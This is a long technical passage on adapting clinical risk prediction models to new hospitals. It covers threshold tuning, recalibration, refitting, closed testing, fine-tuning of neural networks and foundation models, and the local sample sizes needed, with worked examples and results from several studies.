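The best threshold varies by site. In *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 for epilepsy models moved between sites reduced the median loss of accuracy from 0.38 to 0.05 for Kilifi but increased it from 0.10 to 0.17 for Agincourt. *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* reports that a threshold of 0.5 gave many false positives on older film images, even though the model ranked those images adequately. It recommends tuning the threshold at each site.

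A new threshold is enough if staff see only the alert. If they see the predicted risk or discuss it with patients, that risk also has to be accurate.

### Shifting and stretching the risks

Intercept and slope updates both use the formula

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

where the logit of a risk is its log-odds. This is the regression that measures calibration, now put to work as a correction. The hospital fits it to its own patients' predicted risks and outcomes, then passes every future prediction through it. Fixing b at 1 gives the intercept update, which makes the average predicted risk equal the outcome rate in the local sample.

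Take a = −0.5 and b = 0.8. A risk of 30% has a logit of −0.847. Multiplying by 0.8 gives −0.678, and subtracting 0.5 gives −1.178, which is a risk of 23.5%. Other risks change as follows:

| Old risk | Intercept only (a = −0.5, b = 1) | Intercept and slope (a = −0.5, b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 20.6% | 23.5% |
| 80% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

In this example, correcting the intercept alone lowers every predicted risk. Adding a slope below 1 also moves the risks closer together, so those below 7.6% go up.

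A kidney injury model in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* is a clear candidate for an intercept update. Its developers trained it on heart surgery patients in the MIMIC database, 76.2% of whom had kidney injury, and tested it on 395 stays at a hospital in Wuxi, China, where the rate was 28.1%. In the Wuxi test, the calibration slope was 1.06, close to the ideal of 1, but the intercept was −2.11. Adding −2.11 to the logit would lower a predicted risk of 80% to 33%.

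In that case, the two outcome rates alone would have given almost the same answer, since their log-odds differ by 2.10. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which covers models for antibiotic resistance, offers outside hospitals this rate-only shift. But the rates can give the wrong shift, and *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) has two examples. When a model for death after head injury moved from patients with a 24% death rate to patients with a 34% rate, its average predicted risk was still right, so it needed no shift. For a prostate cancer model, the shift calculated from the rates was 1.35, but the shift needed to match the patients' actual outcomes was 2.58.

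The slope matters when a model is overconfident. *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* describes a model for predicting death within a year that had a slope of 0.287 and an intercept of 0.228 on 8,456 MIMIC admissions. Recalibrating with these values changes a predicted risk of 10% to 40% and one of 90% to 70%. Recalibration reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), from 0.277 to 0.227. Predicting the average death rate of 45% for every patient would have scored 0.247, which is better than the original predictions but slightly worse than the recalibrated ones. AUROC stayed at about 0.68.

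### Why the ranking does not change

If the slope b is positive, the correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, so the AUROC stays the same. A slope of 0 would give everyone the same risk, and a negative slope would reverse the order.

This applies when a hospital uses one correction for all its patients and the outcome is yes or no. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fitted a and b separately for each diagnosis group. The order of patients within a group stays the same, but the relative order of patients in different groups can change, so the overall AUROC can change.

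A model with three or more possible outcomes is another exception. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) studied a model that predicts whether an early pregnancy that ultrasound could not locate will turn out to be failed, normal or ectopic (outside the womb). The standard recalibration mixes the model's two log-odds formulas, which can change the ranking.

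### Isotonic regression

Adjusting the intercept and slope can only shift and stretch the predicted risks evenly on the logit scale. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. The usual algorithm sorts patients by predicted risk and averages the outcome rates of neighbours whenever the one with the higher predicted risk has the lower rate. For example, if four equal groups in rising order of predicted risk have outcome rates of 4%, 12%, 8% and 25%, the algorithm merges the middle two and assigns risks of 4%, 10%, 10% and 25%.

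Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two patients' predicted risks, but it does create ties, which can change AUROC slightly. Because the method is flexible, its step-shaped curve also follows chance variation in the outcome rate when there are few local patients.

### Re-estimating the coefficients

Model revision keeps the same inputs but re-estimates their weights from local patients' data. Unlike lighter updates, it can improve how the model ranks patients by risk.

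The IMPACT score, developed from 39,725 procedures in a US registry, predicts complications of heart catheterisation in people with congenital heart disease. In *Validating predictive models on EHRs data*, Quennelle, Malekzadeh-Milani and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2,980 procedures, one per patient, at a children's hospital in Paris. The complication rate was 7.1%, the same as in the original US data, but AUROC was 0.642, compared with 0.752 in the US validation data. A local update raised AUROC to 0.719.

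For this update, Quennelle and colleagues fitted a new logistic regression on 70% of the patients and tested it on the other 30%. They call this recalibration, but recalibrating the output would have left AUROC at 0.642. In the US score, the riskiest of six types of procedure multiplies the odds of a complication by 12.8 relative to the safest, compared with only 2.9 in the Paris version, which treats the six types as equal steps on one scale. Having a single working heart ventricle multiplies the odds by 1.23 in the US score and 2.42 in the Paris version.

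Quennelle and colleagues say that differences in how the data were recorded could partly explain the original score's poor performance. Trained staff filled in the US registry, while software extracted the Paris data from hospital records and failed to find the type of procedure for 12% of patients. The test group was also small. At the average rate, it would have had about 63 complications, which gives an AUROC of 0.719 a margin of error of roughly ±0.07.

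A compromise is to start from the recalibrated coefficients and penalise departures from them, so that a coefficient changes a lot only if the local data strongly support the change. Van Calster and colleagues tried this on the pregnancy model, using 1,422 later patients from the original hospital and 873 from another London hospital. Recalibration alone helped a lot. Refitting with the penalty gave better calibration than refitting without it.

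### Letting the data choose

The closed testing procedure is a way to choose the smallest update that the local data support. It compares a fully refitted model with progressively larger updates:

1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the intercept update. If it does not fit significantly better, use the intercept update.
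3. Otherwise, compare it with the intercept and slope update. If it does not fit significantly better, use that update. If it does, use the refitted model.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test. The test statistic is twice the amount by which refitting lowers the total loss over the local patients. If the simpler model is right, the statistic on average roughly equals the number of extra values that refitting estimates, because estimating more values always improves the fit a little.

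Vergouwe and colleagues applied this to the prostate cancer model, which has seven inputs, using data from 278 men. The first statistic was 326, far above the 8 expected by chance, so the model needed an update. The second was 7.3, close to the 7 expected by chance, so updating the intercept was enough. Refitting the model would have made its predicted risks too extreme, with a slope of 0.86 after correction for overfitting, and left its AUROC at 0.75.

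Statistical support for refitting does not guarantee a useful gain. The procedure selected refitting for the head injury model (822 patients), but AUROC rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. It also selected refitting for a model of serious infection in feverish children (2,019 patients), and AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.77.

The choice of update can also be unstable. Al-Farra, de Mol and colleagues (2021), in *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, updated two models for death within 30 days of a heart valve procedure, using 6,177 Dutch patients, 280 of whom died. For the French model, FRANCE-2, their selection method chose the intercept update. They then repeated the selection on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the same patients with repeats allowed. It chose the intercept update in 339 samples and refitting in 628. Repeated patients make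 chance patterns look better supported, so the figure for refitting is probably too high. Even so, 280 deaths were evidently too few to settle the choice.

### Recalibration compared with refitting

An earlier comparison came out clearly in favour of the lighter updates when local data were limited. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, predicted death within a year of a lung transplant in the US. They fitted a model to patients from 2007 to 2009, updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. A quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. These are the results when each update used only the latest quarter:

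| Strategy | AUROC | Calibration slope | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 |
| Intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 |
| Closed testing | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.116 |
| Refit every time | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.118 |

Refitting estimated 15 numbers from 60 deaths, and its slope of 0.02 means the predicted risks were almost unrelated to the real ones. Closed testing did poorly because it chose refitting in five of the 24 quarters. When the researchers updated only every two years, with about 3,650 patients each time, refitting had an AUROC of 0.601 and a Brier score of 0.114, about the same as recalibration. Its slope was still worse, at 0.57 compared with 0.76 for the intercept update.

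This test concerned changes over time, and the model was weak to begin with, so refitting had little useful information to add. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) found the same pattern with a much better model in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US school students and updated it for four later surveys. The original score kept an AUROC of at least 0.852 throughout. With 250 new students, of whom about 19 to 27 reported a suicide attempt, refitting lowered AUROC by about 0.04. The intercept update beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for each survey. With 1,000 students, the intercept update still ranked students better than refitting did and was usually better calibrated.

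The slope was already close to 1 in those surveys, so only the intercept needed correcting. In 2021 the intercept didn't need correcting either, and updating only added noise.

Hospital data from the pandemic also support small updates. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which updated COVID-19 models on groups of 2,000 patients, every method gave a similar AUROC, and updating only the intercept worked almost as well as updating both the intercept and the slope.

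### When recalibration does harm

Recalibration adds sampling error, which can be larger than the error it is meant to remove. This is hard to see in real data because patients' true risks are unknown. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) therefore used simulated patients with known risks. Ebrahim registered the analysis plan before the main run.

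Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on millions of simulated data tables. They take the development patients' data as a prompt and predict new patients' risks without further fitting. Ebrahim compared three of them with a penalised logistic regression, then recalibrated all four on 100 or 500 local patients. The main measure was the average gap between a predicted risk and the true risk of patients given that prediction.

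Recalibrating with 100 local patients usually made the predictions worse. In one setting, with 500 development patients and a 10% outcome rate, an intercept and slope update raised the average gap for the foundation model TabPFN-3.5 from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. At that outcome rate, a sample of 100 would contain only about ten patients with the outcome. With 500 local patients, the same update usually kept the gap about the same or reduced it slightly. Isotonic regression was the worst method at both local sample sizes.

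In the simulation, recalibration produced large gains when the original model was poor. With 200 development patients and a 3% outcome rate, recalibrating the logistic regression on 500 local patients cut its average gap from 1.9 to 0.8 points. With 3,000 development patients, the same update increased the gap by 0.4 to 1.1 points for the logistic regression and two of the foundation models.

These local patients came from the same population as the development patients, so there was no distribution shift to repair. The simulation therefore shows the cost of recalibrating a model that may not need it. Ebrahim also tested the models on real patients whose outcome rate differed from the development data:

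| Outcome | Rate in development data | Rate in new data | Average gap before | Average gap after, 500 local patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or dependency after stroke | 80% | 55% | 20 to 22 points | 1.4 to 2.3 points |
| Death with sepsis | 4.9% | 19% | 12 to 14 points | 2.5 to 3.3 points |

Recalibration removed most of the error for every model, though recalibrating on 100 patients removed less than recalibrating on 500. Ebrahim labels the real-data results exploratory because parts of the plan for that analysis changed after registration. The shift affected all three foundation models, so a hospital using one still needs to recalibrate it. After recalibration on 500 patients in the simulations, all three were about as well calibrated as logistic regression.

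### When recalibration is not enough

After recalibration on 500 real patients, a test for miscalibration still found errors in 37% to 100% of the repetitions, depending on the outcome. Some of those errors may be too small to matter, because a test on a large group can detect tiny ones. In the simulation, where the truth was known, 86% to 88% of the models that the test flagged after recalibration were poorly calibrated. But only about half of the models that had needed recalibration and then passed the test were well calibrated. Ebrahim helped to develop this test, so the finding that a pass gives only weak reassurance does not come from a competitor.

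Correcting only the output can't fix errors that differ among patients with the same predicted risk. For example, two equally large groups might both have a predicted risk of 20%, one made up of older patients without vasopressors and the other of younger patients with them. If their true risks at the new hospital are 10% and 30%, every output correction still gives both groups the same number. Their average risk is already 20%, so a calibration curve would show no problem. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026), by Ebrahim and two colleagues, matches each kind of error to an update. A wrong average or spread needs a new intercept or slope, a bent calibration curve needs a flexible correction, and errors among patients with the same predicted risk need retraining or new inputs. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*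 likewise advises that researchers may have to re-estimate individual coefficients when inputs have different effects in the new population.

### What the hospital needs

For any update short of estimating new coefficients, the hospital needs only each local patient's predicted risk and observed outcome. It doesn't need source records or access to the network's internals, so it can recalibrate a commercial model whose workings are secret. Ebrahim recommends updating the intercept and slope on at least 500 local patients when the population differs or the development sample was small.

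Refitting a regression model also requires each patient's inputs, defined as in the original model, but not source records. Closed testing has the same requirements, plus the original formula. The hospital should test any updated model on patients it did not use for the update. Measuring the calibration slope precisely can take about 2,000 such patients, according to *External validation of clinical prediction models*.

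## How much of the network has to be retrained?

Refitting a regression on local patients means estimating perhaps a dozen coefficients. A neural network can have millions of parameters, far more than a hospital could estimate from a few hundred patients with known outcomes. Fine-tuning avoids starting from nothing by changing the source model's parameters in small steps:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the loss

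The slope for a parameter is how fast the loss on local patients rises as that parameter increases. A low learning rate and a small number of steps keep the model close to the source version. With too many steps, the model starts to fit chance patterns in the local sample. It can also lose useful patterns learned from the source patients, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Letting only part of the network change also protects against these problems.

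### From one layer to the whole network

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAdapt*, tried most of the options on a single network. It reads five minutes of signals from bedside monitors, passes them through eight blocks of layers and describes them with 512 numbers. An output layer turns these numbers into a risk. The options differ enormously in how many parameters the local patients have to determine:

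| What changes | Parameters trained |
|---|---|
| New output layer on a frozen encoder | 513 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) and a new output layer | 197,121 |
| Last two blocks and a new output layer | 6,306,305 |
| The whole network | 26.8 million |

If the encoder is frozen, its weights stay fixed and the hospital trains only the output layer. The hospital runs each patient's data through the encoder once, stores the 512 numbers it produces, and uses them to fit a logistic regression with 512 weights and an intercept. This takes little computing power. But if the encoder gives two kinds of patients the same 512 numbers, no output layer can tell them apart.

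Retraining only the last blocks is a middle option. The usual reasoning is that early blocks learn general features, such as the shape of a heartbeat, while later blocks learn features more closely tied to the outcome. Retraining only the last blocks may be the wrong choice if the new hospital's monitors produce different-looking signals, because the early blocks would then need retraining too.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and adds a correction to some of the network's matrices. If W is one of these matrices, the adapted network uses

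W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and only B and A change during training. Suppose W has 512 rows and 512 columns, or 262,144 parameters. With a rank of 8, B has 512 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 512 columns. Together they have 2 × 8 × 512 = 8,192 parameters, about 3% as many as W. The total in the table is what 24 such pairs would need, plus the output layer: 24 × 8,192 + 513 = 197,121.

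The product B × A can change every entry of W, but the entries cannot all change independently. With a rank of 1, for example, every row of the correction is a multiple of the same row. This restriction makes it harder for the network to fit chance patterns. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the source model. After training, the hospital can add the correction to W permanently, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

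Continued pretraining may change every parameter, but it doesn't require known outcomes. It suits foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many patients' records without a specific outcome to predict. Pretraining usually means predicting one part of a record from the rest, such as the next diagnosis, test or drug. A hospital can continue this training on its own records and then fit an output layer using patients whose outcomes it knows. The first stage can adjust the encoder to local patients and coding habits, but only the second uses the local relationship between findings and outcome.

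### Regression and tree models

Simpler models offer a similar choice. The previous section mentioned a regression that penalises departures from the original coefficients. Londschien and colleagues use a version that minimises

sum of squared errors on local patients + α × sum of (coefficient − source coefficient)²

A large α keeps the source model, and an α of 0 ignores it. Suppose a model has one input with a source coefficient of 1.0, and the local patients alone would give 0.4. If the input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and α is 100, the new coefficient with 50 local patients is

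(50 × 0.4 + 100 × 1.0) / 150 = 0.80

With 900 local patients, it is (900 × 0.4 + 100 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 0.46. The local data have more influence as they accumulate. To choose α, Londschien and colleagues split the local patients into five groups, fit the model to four of them, and test each setting on the fifth.

Yang and colleagues used a neural network in their COVID-19 study partly because they considered this kind of transfer generally infeasible for tree models. There is a way to do it, however. A decision tree has splits, such as "creatinine above 1.5", and a value in each leaf at the end of its branches. Londschien and colleagues keep the splits and update the values:

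1. Send the local patients down the first tree, so that each one lands in a leaf.
2. Calculate the value for each leaf that would best fit the local patients in it.
3. Mix this value with the old one. If no local patient reached the leaf, keep the old value.
4. Move on to the next tree, which corrects the errors that the updated trees have left.

If the old value is 0.30 with a weight of 0.6, and the local value is 0.10, the new value is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. The hospital chooses the weight with the same five-group test. Keeping the splits requires less data because a leaf value is a kind of average, whereas finding a good split means comparing many thresholds on 100 to 200 inputs. However, the model cannot add a split for a warning sign that matters only at the new hospital.

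### Fine-tuning a model that already works fairly well

The study of four NHS trusts shows how much fine-tuning adds when a model ranks patients well from the start. Yang and colleagues built a small network at each trust to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, then tried each network at the other three trusts. The fine-tuned versions updated the whole network, which had a single hidden layer, using half of the local training patients and a low learning rate of 0.0001. The table averages the results of the three outside networks at each trust:

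| Trust | AUROC unchanged | AUROC fine-tuned | AUROC of local model | Sensitivity unchanged | Sensitivity with new threshold | Sensitivity fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

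Fine-tuning closed between 30% and 60% of the gap to the local models at the three larger trusts, which is respectable given that the local models had twice as many training patients. But AUROC rose by at most 0.02, and a new threshold alone produced nearly all of the improvement in sensitivity. A hospital that only wanted the alert to catch about 85% of cases would have had little reason to retrain any of the network.

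At Bedfordshire, the fine-tuned networks even scored higher than the local model, which was trained on only 85 patients with COVID-19. The test group had only 29 such patients, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Each trust also standardised its own data, giving every input a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues chose this approach because a new hospital may not have access to the source's preprocessing. Standardising locally may also have removed some measurement differences before fine-tuning began, leaving less for fine-tuning to correct.

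### A Stanford encoder in Toronto and Boston

An earlier study gave encouraging results for the frozen encoder. In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) moved a foundation model to a children's hospital in Toronto and to the Boston hospital in the MIMIC database. The model had 141 million parameters and had been pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next code in each record.

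The eight outcomes were death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days and five dangerous laboratory results, such as very low blood sugar. In every test, the researchers froze the encoder and fitted a logistic regression to its output. For comparison, they trained boosted trees on all the local patients with known outcomes and pretrained a new foundation model of the same design at each hospital. The table shows AUROC averaged over the eight outcomes:

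| Model | Labelled local patients | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | All | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford encoder | All | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford encoder, continued pretraining | All | **0.901** | 0.848 |
| Encoder pretrained locally from scratch | All | 0.900 | **0.850** |
| Boosted trees | 128 | 0.752 | 0.710 |
| Stanford encoder | 128 | 0.820 | 0.758 |
| Stanford encoder, continued pretraining | 128 | 0.850 | 0.798 |

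After continued pretraining, the network scored within 0.01 of boosted trees trained on all the labelled patients, using only 128 of them (under 1%).

Continued pretraining also needed far fewer records than starting afresh. With 10% of the training records in Toronto and 40% in Boston, the continued model did not differ significantly from one pretrained on all the local records. Those smaller shares were still the records of roughly 100,000 patients at each hospital. Continued pretraining also requires graphics processors (the researchers used up to four) and staff who can run them.

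A hospital would need more than 128 labelled patients. Guo and colleagues limited the training set to 128 patients but used the full validation set to choose how strongly to regularize the logistic regression. That set contained 15% of the patients, about 5,700 in Toronto and 6,600 in Boston. Guo and colleagues assumed a hospital would need a larger labelled group anyway to check the model.

Half of the 128 patients had the outcome, where there were enough cases. Only 0.6% of the Toronto patients died, so finding 64 deaths would require searching about 11,000 admissions. Training on a balanced sample also inflates the predicted risks, which the researchers corrected with the same odds formula that adjusts a model for a different outcome rate.

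The choice of source hospital had a large effect. Stanford's records include both adults and children, while the Toronto encoder was pretrained at a children's hospital. In Boston, where the patients were adults, the Toronto encoder's average AUROC was about 0.78, below that of the local boosted trees. Continued pretraining raised it to about 0.82, still lower than the Stanford encoder's score there without continued pretraining.

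A foundation model's vocabulary also has to cover the new hospital's codes. Guo and colleagues converted both hospitals' records to a common format, and the Stanford model dropped any code outside its vocabulary of 65,536, so it generally processed 51% fewer recorded events than the locally pretrained model in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston. It still did well, but not for every outcome. For long stays in Toronto, it scored 0.839 even after continued pretraining, compared with 0.866 for the boosted trees.

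### Adapting an intensive care model with a few hundred stays

A more recent model shows how quickly scores can recover when the unadapted version performs poorly. In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) pretrained a network to fill in events and values hidden from the records of 57,726 MIMIC stays. They then fine-tuned it to predict 18 outcomes and tested it on three collections of intensive care records, including eICU and the Swiss database HiRID.

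Without any local training, the average AUROC on these databases was only about 0.65. With 1% of HiRID's labelled stays (about 315), it rose to between 0.812 and 0.861, depending on how the researchers selected events from each patient's long record. On HiRID and the third collection, fine-tuning on 30% of the local stays worked better than training the same network from random starting values on all of them.

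The gain was smaller on eICU, which has 127,549 stays in this study, enough for a network trained from scratch to learn most of what pretraining would have provided.

Part of the improvement may have come from adjusting to missing inputs. The network had trained on 951 kinds of events, but the new databases supplied only 34 to 47. A model missing that many inputs could score poorly even if patients and treatment were the same everywhere, and it might need only a few hundred local stays to learn which remaining inputs to use. The rise from 0.65 is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would help at a hospital that records the same kinds of events as the source.

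### Why no single option wins

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because all their methods used the same patients. Their main test moved the monitor-signal network from MIMIC-III to ALOTT, a database from another intensive care unit. For each outcome, they had 32 local patients with it and 32 without. They also tested the methods on small groups from MIMIC-IV, with only one to six positive patients (those who had the outcome) available for training. The table shows AUROC averaged over six outcomes in each test:

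| Method | ALOTT, 64 patients | MIMIC-IV, 1 to 6 positive patients |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer on a frozen encoder | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LoRA | 0.651 | 0.572 |
| Whole network | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| Best existing adaptation method | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| AutoAdapt | **0.701** | **0.877** |

With 64 patients, LoRA did about as well as retraining the whole network while changing fewer than 1% as many parameters. The frozen encoder was barely better than guessing. By contrast, the frozen Stanford encoder scored 0.798 in Toronto and 0.745 in Boston with 64 labelled patients. It had each patient's whole recorded history, including earlier diagnoses and test results. Five minutes of monitor signals contain much less information, and the encoder for those signals may have been pretrained in a way that discards details needed to predict these outcomes.

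With one to six positive patients, the three simple options performed almost equally on average but differed on individual outcomes. LoRA predicted death better than the frozen encoder did (0.685 against 0.637) but predicted organ failure worse (0.606 against 0.640). On ALOTT, the transport method OTTEHR averaged only 0.553 but predicted a crisis in oxygen levels better than every other method, including AutoAdapt.

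Performance also depended on the starting encoder. Wang and colleagues paired four versions of the encoder, one general and three trained further on deterioration, circulation or breathing, with four kinds of output layer. The average AUROC ranged from 0.505 to 0.626 across the pairs, and the best pair differed between outcomes. The best output layer sometimes differed between encoders, so a hospital would have to choose the two together.

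Trying every method and keeping the best is unreliable with small samples. If a model's true AUROC is 0.65, testing it on 32 patients with the outcome and 32 without gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.13. With 5 and 25 patients in those groups, the margin is about ±0.28. Comparing methods on the same patients removes some of this noise, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 remain impossible to detect. Wang and colleagues found that picking the method with the highest score could be worse than always using one fixed method.

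### How AutoAdapt limits the damage from noise

AutoAdapt treats each complete combination of encoder, update, training rules and inputs as one "recipe". It fits every recipe to part of the local group and scores it on patients left out of that fit, so each patient serves as a test case once. It then combines these scores with other evidence:

- Recipes get credit if the encoder's original training task resembles the new one. An encoder trained on shock and low blood pressure, for example, is a natural candidate for predicting circulatory failure.
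- They also get credit if the encoder's output looks similar for source and local patients, which the hospital can check without outcomes.
- AutoAdapt repeats the comparison with each positive patient removed in turn. If a recipe's lead disappears when one patient is missing, it counts for less.

Any option that trains on local outcomes needs at least four positive patients. LoRA and the last-blocks option should preferably have eight, and the whole-network option 20. An option with fewer than its preferred number also needs a statistically convincing lead.

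AutoAdapt then averages the predictions of the promising recipes, which is safer than trusting one winner. Finally, it mixes the result with a simple default recipe that the researchers chose in advance:

final risk = ρ × risk from the mixture + (1 − ρ) × risk from the default

The number ρ (rho) runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the evidence. If the mixture predicts 40%, the default predicts 20% and ρ is 0.3, the final risk is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%. In a test on ALOTT, AutoAdapt always kept the default with one positive patient. With four or more positive patients, it beat both fixed options the researchers compared it with. Even with 32, its recipe still varied between random samples of patients.

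The gain of 0.045 on ALOTT is plausible but probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues developed the method on that database. Across all 20 ALOTT outcomes, the gain over their earlier reference was 0.034.

The MIMIC-IV result is much less reliable as an estimate for a new hospital. MIMIC-IV was also a development dataset, and it comes from the same Boston hospital as the source data. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV also cover overlapping years, so Londschien and colleagues used only the older part of MIMIC-III. The test groups were tiny, with 6 to 24 positive patients.

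Only one or two local training patients died, fewer than AutoAdapt's own minimum for training on local outcomes, yet it scored 0.847 for predicting death, against 0.685 for the best alternative. The source of this gain is unclear. The safeguards are sensible, but a test on hospitals that were not used in the design would be much better evidence that they work.

### Where borrowed models fall short

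In *Bridging the EHR Divide* (Zhang, 2026), pretraining on insurance records from Taiwan gave about 70% of the AUROC gain that local pretraining gave on US patients, for both outcomes described here. The encoders were pretrained on the records of nearly 4 million patients, then fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV, a US dataset. Each encoder was for one outcome and learned to give similar internal representations to patients who later had that outcome. For death within 90 days, the AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.888 for a network with random starting values and 0.924 for one pretrained on MIMIC-IV. For long stays, the figures were 0.833, 0.785 and 0.855.

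Zhang also tested the encoders on EHRSHOT, a collection of Stanford records, with very few labelled patients. The table shows AUPRC in the 16-shot setting, next to the best of four published models:

| Outcome | Encoder from Taiwan | Best published model |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack within a year | **0.153** | 0.118 |
| High blood pressure within a year | **0.266** | 0.224 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.243 | **0.297** |
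| Admission to intensive care | 0.090 | **0.181** |

The Taiwanese encoders did better on all five diseases tested. Zhang attributes this to the biology of disease being similar in both countries, while admission and discharge depend on local bed availability and habits. This agrees with the long-stay result in Toronto, and it would explain why fine-tuning on a few patients cannot fix a model for intensive care admission. The comparison is uneven, though, because the encoders had already trained on outcomes in Taiwan. Their advantage also shrank or reversed for some diseases when more local labels were available.

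Researchers built one model in Spain and another in the United Kingdom to predict death within a year, using the records of about 1.5 million people aged 65 or over, and then exchanged the models. Fine-tuning improved the models' performance in the other country by 1.8% to 15.5% and improved their calibration, but they still performed 14% to 20% worse than the locally built models.

A hospital system with 1.5 million local patients has little need for a model trained elsewhere, so this comparison is less relevant to a small hospital. The remaining gap is still surprisingly large, because continued training of the whole network on that much data should eventually bring it close to a locally built one. The update may have been too limited, or differences in how the two countries code diagnoses may have made the original parameters a poor starting point.

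A local model does not guarantee an improvement for every patient either. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that classify small patches of colonoscopy images at two Japanese hospitals. Both hospitals used the same models of endoscope, but 21% of the first hospital's images were highly magnified, compared with under 1% of the second's.

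The researchers tested the first hospital's networks at the second, then trained new ones there. The new networks started from general-purpose image weights, so they gained nothing from the first hospital's patients. The table shows the share of patches of each type that the networks classified correctly:

| Tissue | Local lesions | First hospital's networks | Local networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | – | 90% | **96%** |
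| Low-grade precancerous change | 257 | 20% | **65%** |
| High-grade precancerous change | 126 | **67%** | 42% |
| Cancer with shallow invasion | 11 | 4% | **17%** |
| Cancer with deep invasion | 8 | **30%** | 16% |

Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 77%, but the local networks recognised only about half as many patches of deeply invasive cancer. They also recognised fewer patches of high-grade change, though part of that fall is less serious than it looks. The first hospital's networks tended to label everything high-grade, including 62% of the low-grade patches, so they were bound to label many of the true high-grade patches correctly.

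The fall for deeply invasive cancer is probably due more to the shortage of examples. The second hospital had only eight such lesions, and each network trained on about two-thirds of the local lesions. The first hospital had 17, with more than three times as many images. Starting from the first hospital's networks might have preserved some of what they had learned from those images, but Nomiya and colleagues did not test this.

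## How many local patients are needed, and when does outside data stop helping?

A hospital that knows the outcomes of only 25 local patients will usually do best to leave an outside model alone. With 50,000, it may do better to build its own. Londschien and colleagues measured where the best choice changes, using the nine intensive care databases on which they had tested anchor regression. They describe three regimes:

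- With very few local patients, use the outside model unchanged, because adapting it mostly adds noise.
- With more, adapt the outside model to the local patients.
- With a large number, train on local patients alone, because the outside data no longer improves predictions.

### Finding the crossing points

For each database, the researchers drew random groups of 25, 35, 50, 70, 100 and more patients. On each group they adapted the outside model, which for boosted trees meant updating the values in the leaves, and also trained a new model from scratch. They repeated this 20 times at each size. An invented example shows how the prediction errors might compare:

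| Local patients | Outside model, unchanged | Outside model, adapted | Trained on local patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | **0.100** | 0.104 | 0.180 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| 3,000 | 0.100 | **0.092** | 0.100 |
| 20,000 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 60,000 | 0.100 | 0.087 | **0.085** |

In this example, adapting the outside model starts to help above 100 local patients, and outside data stops helping at 20,000. At 3,000, the local model performs as well as the unchanged outside model, so the outside data is as useful as data from 3,000 local patients. The adapted model is still better than both, so this match is not a reason to switch to the local model.

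For five of the six main databases, Londschien and colleagues found that outside data was worth about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. It added nothing once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. At the Chinese children's hospital, outside data was worth only about 100 patients for predicting lactate or creatinine. The hospital's database gained that many in less than a month, growing by roughly 1,400 patients a year.

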